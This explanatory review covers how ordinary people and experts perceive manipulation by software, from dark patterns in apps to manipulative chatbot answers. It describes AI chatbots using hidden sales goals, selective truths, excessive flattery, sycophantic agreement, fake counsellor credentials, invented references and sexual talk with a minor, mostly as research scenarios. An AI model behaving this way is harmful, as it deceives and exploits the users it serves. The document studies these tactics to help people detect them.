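# How ordinary people perceive manipulation by AI systems, and whether experts can predict it

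## What manipulation is and who can judge it

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, often while hiding its aim. Philosophers developed most of the theory with human manipulators in mind, and they still disagree about the definition. Much of the influence on people now comes from software, through the layout of websites and apps and, more recently, through conversations with chatbots. Researchers who want to know how much of this influence is manipulative have to ask experts, ordinary users, or the people being influenced. Whether these groups agree, and whether experts can predict users' answers, depends partly on what each person takes "manipulation" to mean.

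Suppose a shopper has just bought a washing machine for €900 and asks the shop's chatbot whether the €180 extended warranty is worth having. The shop has told the chatbot to sell as many warranties as possible and not to reveal this instruction. The chatbot warmly compliments the shopper on thinking ahead, mentions that a repair can cost €300, describes a family whose machine flooded the kitchen, and recommends the warranty for peace of mind. Every statement is true, but the chatbot leaves out the two-year guarantee that already comes with the machine.

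Each person who might judge whether this reply is manipulative has only part of the evidence. The shopper sees a helpful answer. A stranger who reads the transcript sees the same words but has nothing at stake. Someone who has read the shop's instruction knows about the hidden incentive (a goal that the chatbot pursues without telling the user) but not what the shopper made of the advice. A researcher who counts purchases could establish that the reply increases warranty sales, but not whether it does so by fair means.

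### Persuasion, manipulation and their relatives

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what a person believes or does, including by open and honest argument. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, include both rational persuasion and manipulation in this category. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid health research and shame a client about their body in the same session. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, use "persuasion"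 only for the rational kind, so a sentence about persuasion can mean different things in different papers.

Coercion, such as a serious threat, leaves a person with only one rational option. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and most of this literature treats it as one of several forms of manipulation. A true statement can also be manipulative. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes. The flooded kitchen in the warranty reply works the same way.

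A dark pattern is a design that tricks or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hotel-booking site that makes a city look almost sold out when plenty of rooms remain. Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), and an LLM dark pattern is the equivalent in the wording of a chatbot's answers. Researchers have also categorized these.

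El-Sayed and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. An outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. A process harm is the damage the influence itself does to the person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, whatever happens next. In their view, rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still cause an outcome harm, as when an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat better and the person develops an eating disorder. Conversely, the chatbot's reply might manipulate the shopper into buying a warranty that pays for itself in year three. A person's later regret or satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of whether they were manipulated.

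### Where the accounts disagree

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is covert only if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert guilt-tripping.

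The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026) describes the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 view that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. On this view, a manipulator need not hide what they are doing. Nagging and peer pressure are harder to explain, because people readily call them manipulative even though they need not put anything faulty into anyone's mind. Noggle's later "Mistake Account" (2025) includes them by counting acting against one's own better judgement as another mistake a manipulator can induce. Critics doubt that pressure works that way.

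Carroll and colleagues had AI systems in view and stopped short of a single definition. They describe four dimensions along which definitions differ:

- Incentive: influencing people in a certain way would raise the reward, or lower the loss, that the system receives in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This makes no claim about consciousness.
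- Covertness: the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: on one formulation they discuss, the person would have been better off on balance without the system's action.

Incentive, intent and harm each cause problems as criteria for manipulation. An untrained system with random settings could in principle produce manipulative text without any incentive to do so. There is no agreed way to measure intent in a language model, but a definition that leaves intent out counts accidents as manipulation. Deciding which changes of mind are harmful quickly becomes political.

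These accounts largely agree about the warranty reply, because its aim is hidden, it draws attention to a flood and away from the guarantee, the chatbot has a goal to serve, and the shopper may be €180 worse off. They disagree more about open pressure. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should feel guilty. She cancels the trip.

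If manipulation must be hidden, Mike has not manipulated Janice, because she can see exactly what he is doing. Noggle's 1996 account also seems to imply that he has not, because it counts only mental states that the influencer regards as faulty, and Mike regards the guilt as fitting. Other philosophers in the same tradition ask whether the state really is faulty, and by that standard he probably has manipulated her, since extreme guilt over a holiday is probably faulty. Carroll and colleagues lean towards making covertness a prerequisite. They would call the influence persuasion if Janice was aware of it and assented, and coercion if she was aware and did not. Neither label fits very well, since she remained free to board the plane. Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the target any reasons,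 and Mike's behaviour meets that definition.

Chatbots can also manipulate people without hiding what they are doing. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells them they should be ashamed of a meal.

Some philosophers think manipulation cannot be defined. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that it is a cluster concept with no sharp boundary, and that cases resemble the clear examples more or less closely through features such as exploiting weaknesses or lacking transparency. If he is right, two careful raters can disagree about a borderline reply without either being wrong, and a scale is a better way to rate manipulation than a yes or no.

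The choice of definition also determines what a judge would need to see. Neither a user nor an outside expert with a transcript can inspect a training process, so neither can judge incentive or intent in Carroll's sense. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) avoided part of this problem with a definition that doesn't require intent, but acknowledged that the definition might be too broad. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative *outputs* by how they are likely to influence people. This makes it possible to judge manipulation from the text alone, though the judge must still guess about other people's minds.

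### The ordinary concept

Philosophers often appeal to what people ordinarily call manipulation, but they disagree about what that is. Klenk rejects the view that manipulation is hidden influence, but grants that it captures everyday usage very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation, and many are entirely visible, such as nagging, sulking, making someone feel guilty, and warning that friends will disapprove. People normally use the word to criticise, but several scholars prefer a neutral sense in which manipulation may be harmless or even kind.

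Surveys have looked at the narrower question of where people suspect manipulation without awareness. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* reports three studies, in which 222, 377 and 283 participants rated how much various real-world settings involve such manipulation. Those who thought in general terms suspected it most in scientific research and therapy, while those who thought of their own experience pointed to media and marketing. Age, gender, education, politics and religiosity made no substantive difference. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* covers 961 people in 27 countries, who each described an occasion when they suspected unconscious manipulation. Marketing accounted for 45 percent of the examples, research and media for 11 percent each, and politics for only 3 percent. In all settings, participants believed they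 had kept some free choice.

That last finding fits poorly with Susser and colleagues' image of a puppet on strings, and better with some philosophers' view that a manipulated person still chooses. But these surveys cannot show whether ordinary people think manipulation *has* to be hidden, because the researchers asked about hidden influence, which gave participants no occasion to mention open pressure such as a teenager's nagging. Some evidence suggests that hidden mechanisms bother people. *Public Acceptability in the UK and USA of Nudging to Reduce Obesity* describes a 2013 experiment by Felsen, Castelo and Reiner in which people found influence more acceptable when it was described as working through conscious processes. With two groups and no control, the experiment could not separate a dislike of subconscious influence from a liking for conscious influence.

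Another dispute is over whose usage of "manipulation" should count. A definition based on philosophers' intuitions may reflect a small and unusual population, while one based on surveys may reflect people who have never had to distinguish manipulation from related concepts. Klenk separates the task of finding out what the everyday concept is from that of deciding which concept designers and regulators ought to use. If experts and users disagree, the users may have missed something, or the two groups may only have been answering different questions.

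### The hiddenness problem

It is odd to ask 961 people for examples of influence that escaped their awareness. Presumably they worked it out later or guessed, because on the hidden-influence view they could not have reported it at the time. Susser and colleagues write that we learn of manipulation only afterwards, "if we ever find out at all". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly describes the most effective kinds as shaping a person's judgement without the person fully realising how or why.

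This is a serious problem for anyone who measures manipulation by questionnaire. Suppose nearly all shoppers who rate the warranty chatbot while using it say it is not manipulative at all. An honest chatbot and a perfectly successful manipulator would both get that result. Any shoppers who do complain have noticed the attempt, so on the strict view they were not manipulated. Klenk finds this conclusion absurd. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride does the same thing whether or not the buyer notices, and it seems wrong to say that his act is no longer manipulation because the buyer happens to notice.

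If Klenk's objection succeeds, the difficulty is smaller, because targets can report open manipulation even when it works on them. In one of his examples, a marketing expert nearing thirty recognises the baby-product adverts that follow her around the web and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Ruohonen and colleagues note that many people say in surveys that they are fully aware of being manipulated online, but rightly warn that perceiving manipulation is different from undergoing it.

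Manipulation that is hidden from its target can still be judged in two ways. One is to show the conversation to other people, who are not under its influence and can take their time. But they may not know about the hidden incentive either, and a compliment that worked on the shopper may not work on them. The other is to tell the shopper afterwards what the shop had instructed the chatbot to do. The shopper could already see every word of that conversation and only the aim was hidden, so one sentence of disclosure supplies most of the missing information.

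Disclosure also biases people's answers. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can make them more likely to say yes, since respondents tend to agree with what a question suggests. Someone who has just learned that a chatbot had a secret sales target may reinterpret all its friendly phrases as sinister. A fair test would give the same disclosure to people who had talked to a chatbot with no such target, and measure how many also felt manipulated.

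### Five quantities

The answer to "is it manipulative?" therefore depends on who gives it and when. An *expert label* is the judgement of someone who studies or professionally assesses manipulation. A *lay label* is an ordinary person's judgement of the same material. *Felt manipulation* is what the person in the conversation experiences during it. An *expert forecast* is an expert's prediction of what ordinary people will say. The *measured effect* is how much the influence changes people's beliefs or choices, compared with people who were not exposed to it.

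The invented figures below show how these can differ. One group of shoppers gets the friendly warranty reply. Another gets a plain answer that mentions the existing guarantee and discloses that the shop earns money on warranties.

| Quantity | How a researcher obtains it | Friendly reply, hidden goal | Plain reply, goal disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert label | 20 experts read the transcript | 80% call it manipulative | 5% call it manipulative |
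| Lay label | 200 other people read the transcript | 35% call it manipulative | 45% call it manipulative |
| Felt manipulation | Shoppers rate it during the chat, from 1 to 7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Expert forecast | The same experts predict the lay label | 70% | 10% |
| Measured effect | Extra warranty sales, against a neutral answer | 18 points more | 1 point more |

In this example, the disclosure makes people suspicious of the honest reply, while the friendly reply raises no suspicion and sells the warranty. Experts and lay readers therefore rank the two replies in opposite order. The sales figures happen to match the experts' ranking, but sales alone could not have shown which reply was more manipulative, because a sound argument for the warranty would also have raised them.

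An expert's forecast of how readers will judge a reply is easy to confuse with the expert's own judgment of it. These experts judged the friendly reply manipulative and assumed that most readers would agree. They were wrong about the readers, whether or not the reply was manipulative. An expert who called it manipulative but predicted that only a third of readers would agree would have disagreed with the public and still forecast its judgment almost perfectly.

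## How well people spot dark patterns in apps and websites

The way ordinary people label manipulation is easiest to study with dark patterns, because researchers can show the same screen to hundreds of people and compare their answers with those of experts. In *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020) began by recording ten minutes of use of each of 240 popular free Android apps. Pairs of researchers then went through the recordings and found dark patterns in 95 percent of the apps. The average app had at least seven different types.

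Di Geronimo and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 589 users judged 30-second recordings of apps. Most users did not recognise the dark patterns, which the researchers called "dark-pattern blindness". People did better when they knew beforehand that dark patterns might be present. This improvement is hard to interpret, because the recognition rate would rise whether advance notice helped people tell a dark pattern from ordinary design or only made them more willing to call anything a dark pattern.

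### What a detection test measures

Detection tests differ in what people see and what they know. Some researchers use screenshots, others short clips or a working website. Some give participants a definition and ask them to look for examples, while others hide the purpose of the study and wait to see what people remark on. The answer key usually comes from experts, so a recognition rate is really a rate of agreement with expert labels. If a user flags a screen that the experts passed, the user may be too suspicious, or may have seen something the experts missed. (Asking experts to forecast users' reactions is a different exercise, which another survey attempted.)

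It matters a great deal whether the test includes harmless screens. Someone who answers "yes" every time has a recognition rate of 100 percent and has shown no ability at all. The false-alarm rate exposes this, and signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines the two rates into one measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the recognition rate. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. z(0.5) is 0, and z is positive for larger proportions and negative for smaller ones. The formula assumes that every screen arouses some suspicion, and that a person says "yes" when the suspicion passes their own threshold. d′ is how much more suspicion screens with dark patterns arouse on average than screens without them, measured in standard deviations. A person with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of screen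 apart. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but does not change d′.

Suppose Ana and Ben each look at 20 screens, ten with a dark pattern and ten without. Ana flags six of the manipulative screens and three of the harmless ones, so her d′ is 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78. Ben flags eight manipulative screens and five harmless ones, so his is 0.842 − 0, or about 0.84. Ben recognizes 80 percent of the dark patterns and Ana 60 percent, mostly because he flags more screens overall. He is hardly better at telling the two kinds apart, and each of them judges 13 of the 20 screens correctly. Flagging more may still be useful to Ben if missing a trick is worse than taking a needless second look.

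### Social media screenshots

*Defending Against the Dark Arts* (Mildner, Freye and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 193 regular social media users could tell screenshots with dark patterns from those without. Six researchers in human-computer interaction first searched Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter for 69 known types of dark pattern. The team then picked eight screenshots in which at least two of the six had found dark patterns, and eight in which none had. The participants read a definition of dark patterns and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether each screenshot contained any.

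| Answers counted as noticing | Screenshots with dark patterns | Screenshots without | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 27.6% | 9.3% | 0.73 |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 54.0% | 26.7% | 0.72 |

The published counts of answers are enough to calculate these rates and d′ values, but they pool everyone's answers, so they describe the group better than any one user. Counting "maybe" as noticing doubles the recognition rate but does not improve discrimination. Mildner and colleagues concluded that users could generally tell the two kinds of screenshot apart, and they could, but only modestly well. Even though users had just been given a definition, they answered "no" 46 percent of the time when a screenshot contained dark patterns.

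The same users rated each screenshot from 0 to 4 on five characteristics: whether the design gave unequal weight to the choices, restricted them, hid its own effect, created false beliefs, or obscured or delayed information. The median rating, averaged over the five, was 1.2 for screenshots with dark patterns and 0.2 for those without. Seven of the eight manipulative screenshots had a median of at least 1, and so did two of the eight harmless ones. Combining many users' ratings therefore separated the screenshots better than one user's answer did, although the cut-off of 1 suits these 16 images and would need testing on others. Even so, a Twitter screenshot with dark patterns had a mean rating of 0.60, well below harmless ones from Facebook (1.06) and TikTok (1.10).

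### Finding the trick and naming it

In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) asked people to say what the trick was, because a "yes" alone does not show that a person has seen the same problem as the experts. They surveyed 406 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnic origin. In the "spot the dark pattern" task, participants saw ten interfaces based on real services, which the researchers had redrawn in a uniform style without brand names. Nine contained dark patterns and one, a sign-in page, did not.

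Each interface stayed on screen for 10 to 40 seconds, depending on how much text it had. Participants looked for any element that might influence their behaviour, knowing that some interfaces had none. After the interface disappeared, they described the element in their own words and said what the company was trying to achieve with it. Coders gave each answer a full mark, half a mark or no mark. Participants then read an explanation of each design and rated how likely it was to influence them and how acceptable they found it, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

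On this test, 59 percent of participants correctly identified the dark patterns on at least five of the nine pages, and a quarter managed seven or more. The individual pages varied far more than these totals suggest:

| Page | Fully identified | Partly identified | Likely to influence me (mean) | Acceptable (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel offer with "only 2 rooms left" and similar messages | 84% | 11% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
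| Clothing advert that shames people who decline | 71% | 2% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| Shoe shop that plays down information and highlights one option | 54% | 4% | −0.49 | −1.00 |
| Face-recognition setting that stresses the benefits | 53% | 19% | −0.03 | −0.79 |
| Video service that starts the next episode by itself | 49% | 11% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Flight booking with a confusing opt-out from marketing | 40% | 9% | −0.14 | −0.73 |
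| Privacy settings with data collection already selected | 38% | 11% | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Account-closing page with hidden options and confusing wording | 16% | 20% | 0.36 | −1.17 |
| File-sharing site with one "I agree" for terms and cookies | 14% | 36% | 0.36 | −0.64 |

Whether participants identified a design, thought it would influence them or objected to it were only loosely related. About half identified the trick in the shoe shop, and about half identified the autoplay of the next episode. But they thought autoplay was much more likely to influence them than the shoe shop's trick, and much more acceptable. They objected most to the account-closing page, which very few had understood before they read the explanation.

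Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the sign-in page, so d′ can't be calculated from their results. The written descriptions partly make up for this, since participants who felt vaguely suspicious but named the wrong element scored nothing. But the coders also accepted plausible elements that the researchers had not thought of, which rewards people who list a lot of things. Written answers can also undercount how many people notice a dark pattern. *From Awareness to Action* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier interviews and surveys by the design researcher Colin Gray and others, in which users broadly sensed that something was "off" but struggled to say what, and such users would do badly on this test.

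Younger people did somewhat better. With education, internet use and susceptibility held constant, people under 24 found 1.09 more dark patterns out of nine than those aged 56 and over (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 1.83). People aged 24 to 39 found 0.60 more (0.04 to 1.16), while the 40 to 55 group did not differ reliably from the oldest. People with no education beyond high school found 0.80 fewer than those with a bachelor's degree or vocational training (0.33 to 1.26 fewer), but a postgraduate degree brought no clear further gain. Together, these factors accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores, so age and schooling are weak predictors of how well a person will do. Detection scores also do not establish who gives in to dark patterns. On that question, the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz found that less-educated people were more susceptible.

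Survey participants who spotted more dark patterns felt slightly less vulnerable to them. Each person's nine influence ratings were added up to give a total between −18 and 18. In a regression that also included awareness, worry, acceptability and demographics, each additional dark pattern detected was associated with a total 0.58 points lower (0.26 to 0.90). Someone who found all nine would therefore rate their vulnerability about 5 points lower than someone who found none. The survey measured only perceived vulnerability, not what participants would have clicked. Participants also gave these ratings after reading the explanations, so those who had just learned that they had missed most of the tricks had good reason to think themselves easy to influence.

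Participants generally agreed that design could influence their own behaviour (a mean of 1.05), but how strongly they agreed mostly did not predict how susceptible they felt to the nine designs. Only those who agreed strongly rated themselves clearly more susceptible. The participant quoted in the paper's title knew about the tricks on video-streaming and hotel-booking sites but still felt manipulated by them. Participants also worried more about people in general (a mean rating of 0.60) than about themselves (−0.29).

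### Pressure and concealment

The two designs that UK participants identified most often both put open pressure on the user, one with a message that only two rooms were left and the other with an insulting "no" button. The pages where most people missed the dark pattern relied largely on confusing wording, defaults and missing information. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues suggest that this is because people can only notice that something is missing if they already know what ought to be there. One participant wrote of the face-recognition page, which left out the risks, that "it's just explaining the benefits of using face recognition". The message about the rooms requires no such knowledge, because the pressure is in the words on the screen.

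The social media ratings of Mildner and colleagues suggest the same. Of the five characteristics they tested, unequal choices and restricted choices reliably predicted whether a user would say that a screenshot contained dark patterns. Hidden effects, false beliefs and obscured information narrowly missed statistical significance, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.09, so a larger sample might well have shown an effect for them too.

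In *Deceptive, Disruptive, No Big Deal*, Seaborn, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 30 Japanese participants use a working website for a mock electronics shop. The participants were told they were evaluating its interactive features, and they thought aloud while they browsed, bought things and tried to cancel a membership. Observers recorded whether each participant noticed each of 25 dark patterns unprompted, after a prompt, or only once the researchers had revealed the study's purpose. On average, 17 of the 30 participants missed a given dark pattern.

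Low-stock warnings were among the most visible dark patterns, and 24 people noticed them. Only three people noticed a membership fee that used ambiguous symbols (the ¥ sign, for example, can mean Japanese yen or Chinese yuan). Hardly anyone noticed misleading "original" prices, even after learning about dark patterns and going through the pages again. These prices are an example of concealment, because people who don't know what a product used to cost can't tell a false comparison from a true one.

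The shop slipped a cleaning cloth into the order along with a bottle of cleaner. Although this trick relied on concealment, 23 of the 30 people noticed it, probably because the cloth was visible. A hidden trick is easier to catch if it leaves a visible trace, but visibility was not enough on its own, since only three people noticed the messages about other customers' behaviour in the search menu.

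Participants accepted 47 percent of the dark patterns they noticed as no big deal, called 29 percent deceptive and found 24 percent disruptive. They were most accepting of low-stock warnings and customer testimonials, and one participant described the shop's fake reviews as "word-of-mouth". But 58 percent of those who noticed the extra cloth felt deceived. A user who doesn't mention a countdown or a glowing review may therefore have noticed it and, unlike the experts, seen no problem with it.

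In *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*, MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people silent clips, each about 30 seconds long, of dark patterns on GMC, Honda and Volvo touchscreens. Viewers rated the clips on eleven scales from 1 to 7. The researchers conclude that forced consent, where the user cannot decline, drew the strongest objections. They contrast it with "Privacy Zuckering", which means tricking people into sharing more personal data than they intended. They also describe a "sophistication paradox", in which subtler dark patterns arouse less suspicion and so may be harder to identify.

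Their ratings support only part of this. On average across the three manufacturers, viewers felt less in control under forced consent (3.3) than under Privacy Zuckering (about 4). But they rated Privacy Zuckering slightly less honest (3.4 against 3.5) and slightly more likely to make them share something by accident. So they had some sense of the trick, even if it bothered them less than having no choice.

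The evidence on naming dark patterns is clearer. In a further experiment, 49 other people studied a short tutorial and then labelled clips from cars and online shops. Privacy Zuckering was among the hardest types to name in both settings. The 26 annotators who had searched the cars' software for dark patterns before the experiments had similar trouble, despite their backgrounds in interface design, privacy or car security. Of the 18 who examined Honda's system, nine reported forced consent, three reported Privacy Zuckering and one reported sneaking, which means hiding or delaying information. Five of the 26 found no dark patterns. The annotators explored freely, so some may have missed patterns because they never opened the relevant screens.

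Forced consent doesn't fit well with the idea that people notice open obstruction. It angered the people watching the car clips, but only 14 percent of the UK participants fully identified it on the file-sharing site. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues think people have grown used to such pages. The two tasks also differ, since a viewer can dislike having no "decline" button without seeing this as a manipulation technique. Responses also depend on the particular design. MohajerAnsari and colleagues found that a GMC screen that bundled several permissions scored 5.0 for the user's sense of control, while Honda's version of the same dark pattern scored 3.3. The UK survey had only one or two examples of each type, so it cannot show how visible a whole type is.

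### Screenshots and real use

Screenshots are a reasonable test of whether people can recognise a visible trick when they are looking for one. People would probably notice less in ordinary use, when they are busy with a task such as booking a room and nobody has told them to search the page. The UK participants also came from an online survey platform, and Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues think they were probably more used to websites than the average person.

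A single screenshot cannot show some dark patterns. A subscription that is easy to start and hard to end looks harmless at each step, and Mildner and colleagues deliberately left out designs of this kind. In the Japanese shop, 27 of the 30 participants failed to cancel their membership within the three minutes allowed, on a page that the researchers had left in English. Half had also joined the paid membership unintentionally. A screenshot could have shown the English text or the checkbox, but not how many people would get stuck or sign up by mistake.

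Clips show a sequence of steps, but viewers can't click through it themselves. The people who watched the car clips could not look for a way to refuse, or find out later what they had agreed to. Participants can do both on a live website, but this method has other problems. The Japanese shop contained 25 dark patterns, while an earlier survey had found an average of 3.9 in popular Japanese apps, and there was no version of the shop without dark patterns for comparison. Participants who think aloud may also notice something without mentioning it.

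Lu and colleagues came closest to everyday conditions. Fifteen people visited popular online services as they normally would for two weeks, using a browser extension that pointed out dark patterns. Because of the extension, the study could not show how many dark patterns people would have noticed on their own.

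## Which manipulative chatbot answers people recognise

A browser extension can point out dark patterns on a website because a countdown or a pre-ticked box looks much the same to every visitor. A chatbot, however, writes a new answer each time that depends on what the user has just typed. Two shoppers who ask the same chatbot about the same warranty may get different sales talk, and a researcher who asks the next day may get none.

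The manipulation is also harder to tell apart from ordinary helpfulness. People expect a polite assistant to offer compliments, agreement and follow-up questions, which are usually harmless. A compliment meant to keep someone talking can be worded exactly like a sincere one.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how flattery can arise, without anyone planning it, from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People judge many answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. If the judges tend to like praise and agreement, the chatbot will produce more of both, whether or not they are warranted. The paper also cites experiments by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more sycophantic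 (inclined to tell users what they want to hear).

Dark patterns on websites are usually deliberate, and the standard definitions are based on that assumption. Shi and colleagues instead count any manipulative or deceptive strategy in a chatbot's wording, whether designed or emergent, that steers users towards beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) take the same position in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology. They add that different platforms have different dark patterns, which suggests that unintended behaviour often results from company decisions.

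### Eleven tactics and 34 users

Shi and colleagues started with manipulation tactics from earlier research on interfaces and language models. They then coded 482 incidents involving chatbots or LLMs from two public databases of AI failures, and added, merged or redefined tactics where the incidents did not fit the existing ones. Six of the final eleven tactics, including simulated authority and ideological steering, came from the incidents. For each tactic, they prepared one scenario with two answers, one manipulative and one neutral.

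| Category | Tactic | Manipulative answer in the study | Recognised by (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement and behaviour | Simulated emotional and sexual intimacy | A Disney-princess persona turns sexual with a 14-year-old | 31 |
| | Interaction padding | A long-winded answer about a simple coding error | 19 |
| | Excessive flattery | An estimate that the user's IQ is 130 to 140 | 17 |
| Content and belief | Sycophantic agreement | Praise for a user who has stopped taking medication | – |
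| | Ideological steering | A politically slanted answer about an election | – |
| Decisions and outcomes | Brand favouritism | Amazon products inserted into advice on lighting and sleep | 31 |
| | Simulated authority | A claim to be a licensed mental health counsellor | 29 |
| Privacy and data | Unprompted intimacy probing | Sudden personal questions in a casual chat | – |
| | Behavioural profiling through dialogue | Personal inferences from earlier conversation | – |
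| Transparency and accountability | Opaque training data sources | A summary of a paywalled article | 15 |
| | Opaque reasoning processes | A list of academic references, probably invented | – |

The text of the paper gives the number of participants who recognised each tactic for six of the eleven. Participants recognised about 7.5 tactics on average, with scores from 2 to 11. That average implies that a mean of roughly 23 people recognised each of the other five tactics, though the counts for those five may have varied widely.

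The 34 participants were between 18 and 29 years old and used chatbots regularly. The recruitment advertisement did not mention manipulation, but the researchers asked about it directly in the interviews, which were held over Zoom and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The recognition rates therefore come from people who had been told what to look for, as do most of the rates for websites.

### What gave the tactics away

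Participants reacted fastest when an answer broke a strong social rule. All but three immediately found the princess's behaviour unacceptable, and the counsellor's licence number seemed obviously fake to them. Participants were also quick to suspect an agenda. To them, the Amazon links looked like advertising, and the election answer seemed designed to make one party look bad.

Privacy concerns also made people suspicious, and one participant in the profiling scenario complained that the chatbot knew "too much detail" about them. Others became suspicious when a chatbot praised or agreed with them without giving reasons. One explained the sycophantic chatbot's tactic much as a researcher might, saying it was "echoing your view so you stay engaged".

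People noticed the long coding answer for a different reason. It got in their way, and one person called it "pointless". It is unclear whether they recognised an attempt to influence them, since a badly written manual would have annoyed them too.

Some participants recognised a tactic because they had seen it before. One knew from using ChatGPT that its links and citations often did not match their supposed content, so she immediately doubted the list of references. Another had asked a chatbot for product advice and received "random Amazon links". Similarly, people struggled to notice missing information on websites unless they already knew what should be there.

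Shi and colleagues found three main reasons why people missed a manipulative tactic. Many took it for normal chatbot behaviour, seeing padding as thoroughness and flattery as politeness. Some were focused on the task and did not mind the phrasing as long as the answer contained what they needed. A few trusted the chatbot more than themselves. One participant, who rated their own understanding of AI at 2 out of 5, described a potentially biased suggestion as "objective fact".

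Shi and colleagues found no clear trend between people's self-rated AI literacy and how much manipulation they recognised.

Shi and colleagues compare flattery with confirmshaming, the web design that insults people for declining an offer. Both use emotion to influence a choice, but the emotion is pleasant in flattery. In the UK survey of websites, 71 percent of respondents fully identified the confirmshaming advert, while half of the chatbot users recognised the flattery. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but people may well examine an insult more critically than a compliment.

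### The IQ estimate

In the flattery scenario, a user asks the chatbot to guess their IQ from past conversations and adds, "Be honest—no flattery." In the neutral answer, the chatbot says it has no test results and cannot give an accurate estimate. In the manipulative answer, it puts the user's IQ between 130 and 140, in the top 1 to 2 percent of the population.

One participant with very little knowledge of AI said they would "immediately assume that the AI is right". Another complained that the answer offered no real explanation. A third did not entirely believe the number but still preferred this answer because she wanted "an exact number rather than a vague answer". She later said she would not have realised it was manipulation if nobody had pointed it out. So she doubted the claim without seeing it as an attempt to influence her, which researchers would have missed if they had only asked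 whether people believed the number.

Her preference is also hard to interpret. Only the flattering answer contains a number, so people may choose it because they like praise or because they want their question answered. A third version with a sober estimate near the average would have helped separate these two reasons.

### Noticing, disapproving and resisting

People who recognised a tactic did not always object to it. Shi and colleagues report that participants preferred the manipulative answer in 57 of 310 cases (18.4 percent) in which they had recognised the manipulation. The share varied a lot between tactics:

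- Paywalled article: 10 of 19
- IQ estimate: 8 of 25
- Behavioural profiling: 8 of 29
- Political slant: 7 of 27
- Amazon products: 1 of 31

These totals do not match the recognition counts. If 34 people recognised an average of 7.5 tactics each, that makes about 255 recognitions, not 310, and only 17 people reportedly recognised the flattery, not 25. The larger figures probably include people who recognised a tactic only after the researchers explained it. If so, the 18.4 percent describes how people feel about tactics they either noticed or were told about.

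Interview participants did not always disapprove of what they noticed, or resist what they disapproved of. One participant noticed chatbot flattery but did not object to it, saying that it was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The participant who preferred the summary of the paywalled article still wanted it, although he thought that such summaries might be bad for the economy and society.

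Others disapproved of an answer without calling it manipulative. One participant, for example, felt that the chatbot had "crossed a line" when it suddenly asked personal questions. According to the paper, the same participant thought such questions would be a fun twist in a chat meant as entertainment. If asked only whether the answer was manipulative, this person would have said "no", just like somebody who had noticed nothing.

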